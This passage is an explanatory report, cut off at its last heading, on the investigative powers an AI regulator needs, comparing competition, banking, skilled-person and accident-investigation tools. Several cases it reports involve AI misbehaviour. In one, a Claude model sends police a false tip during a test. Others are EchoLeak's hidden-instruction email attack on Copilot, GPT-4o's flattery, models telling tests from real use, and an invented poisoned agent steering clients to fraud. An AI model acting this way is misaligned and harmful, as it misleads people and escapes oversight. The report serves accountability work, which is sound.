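# What investigative powers an AI regulator needs for learned systems

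## What an investigator of a trained model has to find out

Investigative powers give a public authority the legal means to get evidence from a company that may not want to give it. Competition, financial and safety regulators have had these powers for decades. They can usually order a company to hand over documents, interview people who have a duty to answer, and enter premises. An AI regulator, here any authority that enforces the law against companies that develop or use artificial intelligence, needs all of these powers, since AI companies have emails, minutes and contracts like any other company. But the suspected conduct may be that of a learned system, or trained model, whose behaviour comes mainly from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote. The system may have done something that no employee intended or foresaw. Some of the evidence then consists of billions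 of numbers, some consists of records that a computer may keep only briefly, and some does not exist until somebody runs the model and observes what it does.

### How developers make and run a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect and filter data, which for the largest models comes from across the internet. In pre-training, they pass this data through a neural network, which is made of layers of simple calculating units. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, whenever the output misses its target. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as it proceeds. In post-training, they refine the model either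 by training it on further examples of the behaviour they want or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others.

Developers turn a trained model into a system by adding other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Developers usually also add a system prompt, a set of instructions that accompanies every use. They then deploy the system, either to the public or only inside the company, and continue to monitor and update it, so the system in use in June may differ from the one in use in March.

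Running a trained model on an input is called inference. The weights stay fixed while the model computes a long series of intermediate values, called activations, and uses them to compute its output. Many current systems also produce a chain of thought, which is text that sets out intermediate steps before the answer. An agent is a system that can use tools, such as a browser, a memory or a bank account, over many steps with little human oversight. If the operator keeps logs, they contain the inputs, outputs, settings and every tool call.

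### Why the source code does not reveal the behaviour

Source code would tell a regulator less about a language model than about ordinary software. Andrej Karpathy's *microgpt* (2026) shows why with a 200-line program that contains the whole method behind a language model, from reading the data to generating text. Karpathy trained it on about 32,000 first names. The model has 4,192 weights, which start as small random numbers. At each of 1,000 steps, the program takes one name, computes a probability for every possible next letter, measures how little probability went to the correct one, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce that error. The error starts near 3.3, the value for random guessing among 27 symbols (−log(1/27)), and falls to about 2.37. After training, the program generates new names, such as "karia" and "vialan".

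The program learns which letters tend to follow which from the file of names, and stores that information in the weights, not the code. The same 200 lines would produce city names or short poems if trained on those instead. An investigator with only the code could not tell which of these the program would print. With the weights as well, the investigator could run the program and see, but two runs may differ because it draws each letter at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the most likely letters dominate the draw, so the settings of a run are also evidence.

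The same thing happens in a full-size system. The social network X has published about 615,000 lines of the code that selects posts for its users, and said in 2023 that outsiders could use the release to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through the code. They reached 13 dead ends where running code depends on something X did not release, including the model that scores the posts. The code shows that X weights the model's predictions with 30 multipliers and adds them up, but the published value of every multiplier is 0.0 because X sets the real values elsewhere.

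If an author had a paid blue checkmark, an explicit rule in X's 2023 code multiplied their posts' scores by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. That rule no longer runs in the 2025 code. The ranking model now takes paid status as one input among many, and Bekavac and Mayer could not determine whether it raises or lowers a post's score. The published code also contains old components that nothing calls any more, so a reader who didn't check whether they were still used would report mechanisms X has abandoned.

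Reading the code can still answer some questions. For example, X's rule that drops posts older than 48 hours is written plainly in the code, so an investigator can find it there. But lawyers have recognized for some time that code alone is not enough. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls source-code disclosure a partial solution, and quotes the scholar Christian Sandvig's suggestion that discrimination may arise from an algorithm and its data together, with neither sufficient alone.

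### The evidence, and three levels of access to it

Researchers sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access an investigator sees only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds the logs, prompts and configuration. White-box access adds the weights, the training data and the training records. These definitions follow Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, who also give one of the fuller inventories of what an investigator might collect. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, add the papers and people of the company itself. Put together, the inventory looks like this:

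| Evidence | Where it arises | Access level that includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Running the system | Black-box |
| Logs, chains of thought, tool-call records | Running the system | Grey-box |
| System prompt, filters, tool permissions, documents the system can look up | Building the system around the model | Grey-box |
| Version identifiers and change logs | Updates | Grey-box |
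| Activations | Running the model | White-box |
| Weights and checkpoints | Pre-training and post-training | White-box |
| Training records: training code, settings, logs of the run, human ratings | Pre-training and post-training | White-box |
| Training data, with its sources | Data collection | White-box |
| Internal test results | Before and after release | None; a demand for documents |
| Staff messages, approval emails, board minutes, interviews | Throughout | None; a demand for documents or testimony |

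The last two rows matter because an investigator could have every weight of a model and still not know what its makers discussed before they released it. The items also differ widely in how long they last, from activations that may disappear within a single request to training data that a developer may keep for years.

Some developers already publish much of the white-box part. *Olmo 3* (2025) is a language model released with all its intermediate checkpoints and the data for each training stage, including 9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of source text for pre-training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) likewise comes with its code, datasets and checkpoints from each stage, so that others can retrace the whole process. So a developer can keep such a record and hand it over in usable form. Most leading companies treat the same material as confidential, and even a fully open release cannot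 include the logs of businesses that later deploy the model.

Usage of the three terms varies. Brundage and colleagues use "grey-box access" to mean a partial view into the model, such as its chain of thought or its raw scores before they become probabilities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) says white-box access typically excludes the training data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) puts documentation, training data and internal test findings in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. A regulator that simply demanded "white-box access" in a legal order would risk a dispute over what the order covered, so it is safer to list the items required.

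Dehghantanha and Homayoun use an invented case to show how much an investigator's findings depend on the level of access. A financial firm deploys another company's agent to advise its clients. Over several weeks, the agent starts steering them towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm, with grey-box access, can line up prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls, and can show that a corrupted document alone does not reproduce the behaviour. The provider, with white-box access, can trace the steering to poisoned training examples. A regulator with black-box access can demonstrate the harmful pattern but cannot tell whether the fault lies in the model or its inputs, and by the time it arrives the provider has updated the model. The case is a thought experiment and not a measurement, but it shows that the regulator starts with the least access of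 the three unless the law lets it compel the other two to share what they have.

### Four questions about one event

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relays the company's account. In an automated test, the model had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out, and one page had a police tip form. Anthropic's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

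Whether or not this broke any law, an investigator could ask four separate questions about it. What happened on 18 July? How often would this model, under instructions like these, do something similar? What did Anthropic's staff know, when did they know it, and what did they do about it? Is the company's public account true, including its statement that it has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations?

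Investigators establish what happened in an incident mainly from grey-box evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what they need: the prompts, the outside material the agent took in, its chain of thought and actions, the state of its tools, and the exact version and settings. The paper applies this list to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a malicious email with hidden instructions could extract a user's confidential data. Public advisories describe the attack, but outsiders cannot tell from them whether Copilot failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or distinguished them and carried them out anyway. The two defects need different repairs. The email, the intermediate prompts and the chain of thought might show which one occurred, though a chain of thought does not always match the computation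 that produced the answer.

A single log entry is seldom enough to investigate an incident involving an AI agent. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) argues that a report should describe such an incident as a trajectory, the sequence of steps that ended in the harm. It points out that existing logging rules prescribe no specific fields for tool calls, for what an agent writes to its memory, or for tasks it delegates. An operator could comply with these rules and still lack the record an investigator most wants. One company may also not hold all the evidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that a business deploying a model may be unable to monitor the text its users supply, and that logging more of it raises privacy concerns.

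Logs of one event do not establish what a model does in general, let alone what it can do. To find out, someone has to evaluate the model by running it many times on chosen inputs. Black-box access is enough to begin, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as the minimum for any audit because the answers come from the system at issue. In the Philadelphia case, an investigator could rerun the task on copies of web pages and count the form submissions. Testing what a model can do requires different tests from those for what it does, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may be able to fulfil it once someone gets round the refusal. This is why Brundage and colleagues include versions with minimal safeguards among the things an auditor may need. For any result, the version under test has to be the one that was in service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*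 also records that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it seems.

An investigator also has to find out what the company knew and did, which neither logs nor evaluations reveal. The useful evidence is much like that in any corporate inquiry: internal test results, approval emails, escalation threads, board minutes and the recollections of staff. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it excessively flattering. As Ezell and colleagues recount, the company later wrote that several changes had each looked beneficial but might together have caused the problem. Investigators would want to see what the tests had found before the release, who read the results and who approved the update. They may well find that nobody knew. A developer can be honestly ignorant of why its own model misbehaves,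 and the law may treat that quite differently from a warning that managers read and set aside. Sometimes responsibility may be easier to trace. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The company blamed a change to the system prompt, and a change log should show who made it.

An investigator has to check a company's public statements against all of the above, since they may concern an incident, a capability or the company's own conduct. For example, X states in a comment in its published code that a label for each post's political leaning is "used only for metrics tracking" and does not affect recommendations. Bekavac and Mayer found the released code consistent with this, as no filter or ranking step uses the label. They also found that the system can record how many left, right and neutral posts it served to each identified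 viewer, though this feature is off by default. They could not establish whether X has turned it on, or whether advertising or other unreleased services use the counts. An investigator could settle these questions only with the live settings and a list of the services that read those logs.

### What makes an inquiry an investigation

An investigation here means a compulsory inquiry into a suspected breach of law. Other forms of scrutiny often use the same methods and examine the same files, but they lack the compulsion, the suspected breach, or both.

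Regulators can carry out routine supervision without suspecting a breach. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the law on online platforms, the largest services must regularly assess the risks they create, and regulators can require them to explain the design and logic of their recommender systems. The Act also lets vetted researchers apply for non-public data to study systemic risks, not to prove a breach by one company.

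In a commissioned audit, an independent firm checks a company's claims and practices, normally under a contract with that company. Brundage and colleagues want these audits to go much deeper. They write that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information. Voluntary research access depends entirely on the company's consent. X, for example, chose what to release, and no law required it to release anything. Access by consent can still be very useful. The British and American government AI institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that developers then fixed.

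Brundage and colleagues would prefer private auditors to government ones for most of this work, partly because private firms can pay for scarce expertise and partly because spreading the authority makes politically motivated inquiries less likely. They leave enforcement after a violation to the state, and the standard of proof changes at that stage. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that forensic findings have to survive a challenge, in court or before a regulator, from an opponent with strong reason to dispute them. An investigator therefore has to show where each file came from, who handled it, and that the model being tested is the one that caused the harm, whereas an engineer debugging a model can act on a good guess.

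## The powers competition, financial and safety regulators already have

Legislators wrote most investigative powers with a particular kind of wrongdoing in mind. Competition authorities look for secret agreements, so their powers centre on emails and meetings. Bank examiners look for hidden losses, so they work inside the bank and read its files. Accident investigators look for what failed, so they take possession of the wreckage. An authority that enforces the law against an AI company will usually be one of these regulators or have powers copied from one.

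Competition regulators' powers largely depend on somebody having written the evidence down, so they mostly don't work well on a trained model. Financial regulators' powers depend less on written evidence, and supervisors have examined banks' statistical models for years. The powers of transport and product safety regulators mostly don't depend on it.

### Competition and consumer protection

The European Commission enforces the EU's rules against cartels and the abuse of dominant positions. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) sets out its investigative powers. Article 18 lets it ask a company for "all necessary information", either by simple request or by formal decision. A company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring it. A formal decision is binding, and if the company answers late, incompletely or wrongly, the Commission can fine it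 up to 1% of its total turnover in the previous year. It can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the company fails to comply. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the fine could reach €100 million and the daily penalty about €1.4 million.

To request information from a company, the Commission has to state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. It does not have to show first that the company broke the law. Under Article 17 it can question a whole industry without suspecting a particular company, for example because prices there barely move. The law firm Orrick (2024) warns clients to expect requests for hundreds of thousands of documents. It says these include every draft, because the Commission believes that drafts reveal what a company really intended.

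The Commission's power to interview people is much weaker. Under Article 19, it can interview only people who consent, and the regulation sets no fine for misleading answers. Officials have stronger powers during an inspection, when Article 20 lets them ask any member of staff to explain facts or documents related to the subject of the inspection. If an employee answers incorrectly and the company doesn't correct the answer by the deadline, the company can face the 1% fine.

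Inspections, often called dawn raids, are the best-known of these tools. The European Commission's *Inspections* lists powers to enter premises, examine and copy business records, seal rooms and records, and question staff. If the Commission orders an inspection by formal decision, the company must submit or face the same 1% and 5% penalties. If a company resists, the national police can help the officials get in, though some countries require a judge's approval for that. The judge may ask why the Commission suspects a breach but may not question whether the inspection is necessary. To search a manager's home, the Commission needs a reasonable suspicion that records relevant to a serious violation are there, and a national judge's permission beforehand.

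Obstructing an investigation can also increase a company's final penalty. Orrick describes a case about industrial bags in which an employee destroyed a document. Although the company later produced a copy, its fine rose by 10%, or €10.5 million.

These powers suit the investigation of a cartel, which leaves behind emails, diaries and price lists, but they only partly suit the investigation of a trained model. Article 20 covers business records "irrespective of the medium on which they are stored", so officials could reasonably treat logs, training records and even a file of weights as records and copy them. None of the five powers, however, covers running a copied model on new inputs. A company could object that officials who came to examine its records have no authority to create new ones.

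In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces both competition and consumer protection law. Its main tool is the civil investigative demand under section 20 of the FTC Act. According to the FTC's (2025) memo on its own powers, both this demand and a subpoena can compel existing documents and oral testimony. A civil investigative demand can also require written reports, written answers to questions and "tangible things", and the agency can serve one on a company outside the territory of any US court. Staff who investigate unfair or deceptive practices can use only these demands, while competition staff can use either these or subpoenas.

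Written answers are especially useful when the suspect conduct is a model's, because the investigator can ask for information that no existing document contains. A demand for documents will produce a change log only if the company kept one. Even without a log, the investigator can require the company to work out which version of the model was running on a given day and to take responsibility for the answer.

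The FTC faces a low threshold for compelling evidence. The Commission must pass a resolution that authorises compulsory process, and section 20 requires reason to believe that the recipient may hold relevant material. The FTC does not need reason to believe that somebody is breaking the law until it files a complaint. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or simply to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law.

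But the FTC has a harder time than the European Commission when a company refuses a demand. The company can first petition the FTC's commissioners to narrow or cancel it. If the company still doesn't comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court for an order, and the company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys that order. A company with good lawyers can gain time at each step, which matters if some of the evidence is short-lived.

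Section 6(b) of the same Act lets the FTC order a company to file reports or answer questions about its organisation, conduct, practices and management. A company that ignores the order receives a notice of default and, starting 30 days later, owes a penalty for each day it still doesn't comply. The FTC can also use these orders for broad studies with no enforcement purpose, and can publish parts of what it learns. In 2016, for example, it published a report on patent assertion entities, which make their money by enforcing patents. An agency can learn from such a study what companies in an industry normally test and record, and so notice later when one of them has not, though the study itself doesn't prove a breach.

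### Continuous examination of banks

The FTC's general authority does not extend to banks, which have their own supervisors. These supervisors can examine a bank without suspecting it of wrongdoing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), for example, supervises US national banks. Under the law set out in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations*, OCC examiners inspect each bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary, and may look into all of its affairs and question its officers under oath. If a company affiliated with a bank refuses to cooperate, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day, which is trivial for a large bank, but it could also forfeit its rights and franchises and so lose the right to operate.

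The OCC examines the largest and most complex banks continuously. Its *Large Bank Supervision* (2018) explains that the agency assigns examiners to work at these banks full time under an examiner-in-charge, whom it replaces periodically to keep the role objective. Because these examiners already know a bank's systems and staff, they do not have to work out how it operates from documents after something goes wrong. Smaller banks get less attention. As of January 2026, the OCC has dropped all the examination activities that its own policy had required at community banks, although each of these banks still gets a full on-site examination in every supervisory cycle (OCC, 2025).

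Examiners mainly look for financial weakness, so much of what they read is loan files, accounts and minutes. But banks have also long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan or to flag suspicious payments, and supervisors have had to assess those too. They worked from guidance issued in 2011 until April 2026, when the three federal banking agencies replaced it with the text in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*.

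The 2026 guidance describes three parts of checking a model, which banks call validation. First, experts examine the model's design, its assumptions and the choice of data. Where the theory behind a model is hard to assess, they may use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. Second, they compare its outputs with what happened. Third, they keep monitoring it in case customers or markets change. The people who do this should be independent and senior enough to get the model changed.

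The second part, called outcomes analysis, is the closest that routine financial supervision comes to studying a model's behaviour. Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers, or 200, will default. If defaults were independent of one another, the standard deviation would be √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14, so chance alone would rarely produce more than about 240. If 400 borrowers default, either the model is wrong or something has changed that it did not take into account. Seeing this does not require understanding the model's weights or finding an incriminating email.

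An AI regulator could not simply borrow this method. The bank tests the model, and examiners judge how well it did so. When a bank buys a model from another company, it may never receive the code, the data or the method, but the guidance still recommends that it monitor the results. The Bank Service Company Act lets the agencies examine certain services that an outside firm performs for a bank as if the bank performed them itself, though it is less clear how far this power extends to the developer of a general-purpose model.

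A chatbot's answers also cannot be checked against outcomes as loan predictions can, because most of them don't predict anything. The agencies left generative and agentic AI out of the guidance, calling them novel and rapidly evolving, but it still covers learned models that score credit applications. The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that result from poor control of models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the agency's examiners' booklet on the subject, along with its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

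The OCC filled some of this gap in November with a framework for its examiners (OCC, 2026). It covers generative and agentic AI, which the agency calls "Super Intelligence" in line with an executive order. The framework sorts systems by the harm that a failure could do and by how much authority they have, rather than by how advanced they are. A simple rule-following program that can send payments may therefore deserve more scrutiny than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists what a bank may want to document, including who may use a system, which data and tools it can reach, and what it does with prompts, outputs and logs. These records would be close to the grey-box evidence that an incident investigator needs, but the framework creates no duty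 to keep them.

Bank examiners can ask about AI under their existing powers. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, gave them a set of questions, document lists and risk tiers in September. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to check that these systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance stopped short of rules. That seems right about access, since an examiner who can look into all of a bank's affairs can also look into its chatbot.

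In 2026 it became harder for bank examiners to turn a finding into a formal criticism. Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement* reproduces the OCC's announcement of a joint rule with the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on "matters requiring attention", the notices examiners use to tell a bank to fix a problem. The Paypers' *OCC revises bank enforcement and supervision policies* reports that the Comptroller, Jonathan Gould, wants examiners to put material financial risks and substantive violations ahead of concerns about policy, process or documentation. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked the agencies to scrap the new limits, saying they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with risks from AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

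The change of emphasis creates a difficulty for learned systems, because nobody may be able to check a decision afterwards if there is no record of which model version made it. A missing loan document, by contrast, may well be a technicality if the loan is sound.

### Reviews that the firm pays for

British financial regulators can make a company pay for an outside expert to investigate it. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 provides for a report by a "skilled person", typically an accountancy, law or consulting firm. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) uses these reviews when a firm's activities concern it or when it needs further analysis, so it does not have to suspect a breach. The FCA can appoint the expert itself or approve one the firm chooses. In both cases, the FCA sets the scope and the firm pays. If the firm refuses to cooperate and has no reasonable excuse,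 a court can treat it as if it were in contempt.

The reviews are expensive and uncommon. Three that finished in the insurance sector in the year to March 2026 cost £624,783.64 in total, or about £208,000 each on average, according to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026). The firm hired the expert in two of these cases, and the FCA did so in the third. The FCA's *Number of Skilled Persons Reports commissioned in 2025/26 Q3* lists 11 new reviews between October and December 2025, six of which concerned either governance or controls and risk management. Its *Number of Skilled Persons Reports commissioned in 2025/26 Q4* lists only four in the next three months.

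This arrangement would let an AI regulator bring in people who know how to examine a model without employing them, and the company under review would bear the cost. The regulator, not the developer, would decide what the expert must look at, which removes one weakness of a commissioned audit. Another weakness partly remains, because an expert that the company chose and pays may hope to work for it again. That may be hard to avoid in a field with few qualified people. The FCA can deal with this by appointing the expert itself.

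The evidence from a skilled person's review depends on its terms. In most reviews, an expert reads files, interviews staff and tests whether controls work, but a regulator could also ask the expert to run a bank's model on a set of invented customers. The UK has already extended this power beyond finance through the Online Safety Act 2023, which lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require a skilled person's report on an online service.

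### Accidents and recorders

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents and selected accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. An accident is enough to start an investigation, even if nobody suspects an offence. Under chapter 11 of Title 49 of the US Code, NTSB staff who show their credentials and a written notice may enter the accident site or the place where the wreckage lies, and do whatever the investigation requires. They may inspect related records, processes and facilities, and test the aircraft and its parts. The Board alone decides who performs a test, what kind of test it is and who watches.

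After a crash, an airline must preserve the wreckage and the recorders until the US National Transportation Safety Board takes custody of them or releases them. Anyone who knowingly removes, hides or withholds part of a crashed aircraft faces up to ten years in prison. The Board can also subpoena witnesses and documents, and a federal court can enforce those subpoenas.

Flight recorders provide the clearest example of evidence collected automatically, without anyone having to notice a problem at the time or be willing to report it. An airliner's data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of measurements such as altitude, airspeed and the position of the controls. On most modern airliners, it stores 88 or more of these measurements. A separate recorder captures sound in the cockpit. Many cars also carry a much simpler device that stores speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash.

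The NTSB has few staff for the range of machines it investigates, so it relies on what it calls the party system. It invites the manufacturer, the operator and others whose products or employees were involved to contribute technical experts, who work in groups under an NTSB investigator. Nobody has a right to take part except the Federal Aviation Administration in air accidents. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers as their representatives, and may not release information about the investigation without permission. They can propose findings at the end, but the NTSB writes the report.

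The system lets investigators draw on the knowledge of the engineers who built the machine, but it also creates a conflict of interest, because the engineers' employer may soon be defending a lawsuit over the same accident. The law reduces this conflict a little by barring the Board's reports from evidence in civil suits for damages. The Board can also expel a party, as it did with Tesla in April 2018 after the company published details of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, that the Board was investigating. Tesla said it had withdrawn. The investigation continued because the Board's legal powers did not depend on Tesla's goodwill.

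One NTSB investigation shows what this model can do with a learned system. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's stored data showed that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path properly. The NTSB found that the system's designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and it criticised Uber's assessment of safety risks and supervision of its drivers.

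So the investigators established, second by second, what had happened inside a trained system, and connected it to choices people had made. They could do this because the car kept detailed logs and Uber's engineers could interpret them. Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through revised software, which recognised the pedestrian in time. The replay was useful evidence about the repair, but Uber ran it itself, and used newer software than the version running in the fatal crash.

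The NTSB determines the probable cause of an accident and makes recommendations. It cannot fine anyone or order a recall, which may make companies more candid with it. An authority that has to prove a breach of law cannot count on the same candour.

### Vehicles and other products

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforces safety law against car makers. Section 30166 of Title 49 of the US Code lets it take testimony and order companies to file reports or answer questions, under oath if it wishes. It may inspect factories and records, and may impound a vehicle involved in a crash for up to 72 hours. It can request information to check whether a company has complied with the law, so it does not need proof of a defect first. Companies that refuse face civil penalties that increase each day.

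NHTSA has used this power to obtain evidence that would not otherwise exist. Since 2021 a standing order has required companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving system, or an advanced driver-assistance system, was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Under a 2025 amendment they have five days to report the most serious ones, such as those in which someone dies or is taken to hospital. Hundreds of reports together may show that a system keeps making the same mistake. But a raw count of crashes is not enough to determine which system is safer, because companies drive very different distances in very different places.

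The order also gives NHTSA a way to catch a false account. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, although the company had video of it. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports.

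NHTSA has examined software too. When Toyota drivers reported sudden acceleration around 2010, it asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause. They went through more than 280,000 lines of code, exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation and found no electronic fault that could explain the large throttle openings. People wrote that code, and enough experts with enough time can follow it, but they would learn very little from reading a neural network's weights in the same way.

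In the EU, the powers that come closest to testing the product itself are in Regulation 2019/1020 on market surveillance, which covers goods from toys to machinery. Under Article 14, each country must give its authorities the power to demand technical documents and data, including access to embedded software where they need it to assess compliance. The authorities must also be able to inspect business premises without notice, and to acquire samples under a false identity, examine them and reverse-engineer them. They choose what to check according to risk, so they don't need to suspect a breach first. National law sets the penalties. Orrick notes that national authorities will use the regulation's powers for most investigations under the AI Act.

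Buying a sample anonymously prevents a manufacturer from preparing a special one for the inspector, but it does not help if the product can detect the test. For years Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the test and turned up the pollution controls. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring exhaust on the open road. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed this behaviour, whereas a trained model may learn to distinguish tests from real use without anyone intending it.

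### How far the powers depend on written evidence

In competition law, the claim mostly holds. The European Commission can collect records and ask people about them. The FTC can require a company to write new answers, but these are still the company's own words. Regulators can use these powers to obtain much of the important information about an AI company, including its internal test results, but not the results of a test the company never ran.

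Bank model review is a partial exception. It judges a model by what it does, but the bank runs the tests and the current guidance omits the systems that now cause most concern. Crash recorders are a different kind of exception because they capture behaviour that nobody described, but they record only the quantities that somebody chose beforehand. Aviation regulators could choose those quantities because they had learned from decades of crashes which measurements help explain one, and nobody has comparable experience with AI agents.

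Product sampling relies least on written evidence, because the authority produces the evidence itself. It works best with a product that stays the same after purchase, such as a toaster. A model that runs on its developer's servers is not in the inspector's possession, and the developer may change it from one day to the next. More specific laws than these determine whether an authority can order a developer to make the right version available for a test.

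The table sets each tool against the four questions that an investigator has to answer about a trained model.

| Tool | What happened? | How does the model behave in general? | What did the company know and do? | Is its public account true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU competition information request | Yes, if logs survive | Existing test results only | Yes | Yes, by comparison with internal documents |
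| EU competition inspection | Yes, from copied logs | Existing test results only | Yes, including drafts and messages | Yes |
| EU competition interview | Only if the witness agrees | Opinion, no measurement | Only if the witness agrees | Weak: no fine for a misleading answer |
| FTC civil investigative demand | Yes, with a written reconstruction | Existing results and written explanations | Yes, with testimony | Yes |
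| FTC section 6(b) order | Partly | The company's own description | Partly, mainly its general practices | Partly, by comparison across companies |
| Bank examination | Yes, inside the bank | Through the bank's tests | Yes, often as it happens | Yes, for the bank's own statements |
| Bank model review | Rarely | Yes, for models that predict measurable outcomes | Partly: whether the bank tested the model and acted on the results | Partly |
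| Skilled-person review | If the scope includes it | If the scope includes tests | Yes | Yes |
| NTSB investigation | Yes, its main strength | Partly, from tests and replays | Partly, as far as it explains the accident | Partly |
| Vehicle-safety orders | Yes, for crashes within the order | Partly, from patterns across reports | Yes, from records and sworn answers | Yes, where reports and recordings differ |
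| EU product inspection and sampling | Rarely | Yes, for a product the authority can obtain | Partly, from technical documents | Yes, for technical claims |

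## Preserving evidence before it is lost

A regulator cannot obtain a log that the company has already deleted. Witnesses and most emails will usually still be available a year later, but the records of a running model can be deleted much sooner. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the company normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it. It also deletes the inputs and outputs of its API, the interface through which other businesses use its models, after 30 days.

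Companies often disclose incidents long after they happen. Anthropic disclosed its model's false tip to Philadelphia police 83 days after the model sent it during a test. If the company had kept the test's logs for only 30 days, it would have deleted them more than seven weeks before the public heard of the tip. An investigator therefore has to stop the deletion first, often before knowing whether anyone broke the law.

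### Which evidence disappears first

Digital investigators have long collected the shortest-lived evidence first, starting with a computer's memory and ending with archived disks. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this practice to AI systems. Their "order of volatility" has nine steps, starting with what vanishes fastest:

1. **Accelerator memory.** The specialised chips that run a model hold its activations and other temporary values. New computation overwrites them, sometimes within a single request. Recovering them is mostly an aspiration for now, and usually needs recording tools that were in place before the incident.
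2. **The context window.** This is the full text the model received for one request, including the system prompt and any documents the software looked up. It usually disappears with the request unless the operator logs it.
3. **Network and tool traffic.** An operator can capture an agent's calls to outside tools in transit, but only if the capture is already running.
4. **Host memory.** The server's ordinary memory holds the current state of the agent software. Investigators know how to copy it, but their tools do not yet interpret it well.
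5. **Serving logs.** These record requests, responses and routing decisions. They are usually easy to copy, if the operator kept any.
6. **The retrieval store.** This is the collection of documents the system can look up. It changes whenever somebody adds or removes one, so a copy shows a single moment.
7. **Agent traces and memory.** Some agent software saves a record of the agent's actions and of what it has stored for later use.
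8. **Checkpoints and weights.** These are stable, and simple to copy for whoever holds them.
9. **Training data and its history.** This is the most stable evidence, and usually stays with the original developer.

The practical rule is to collect the most volatile evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would prove more. If a regulator opens a case weeks after an incident, the evidence covered by the first four steps is usually gone, except for whatever the operator happened to log. The regulator then has to start at step five, with a deletion schedule already running.

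The list ranks evidence by how fast it typically decays, but a company can delete any of it sooner. Training data comes last on the list, yet OpenAI deleted data it had obtained from LibGen, a pirate library of books. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that a judge ordered the company in November 2025 to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion. Durable evidence therefore needs protection too.

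### Who can reach the evidence

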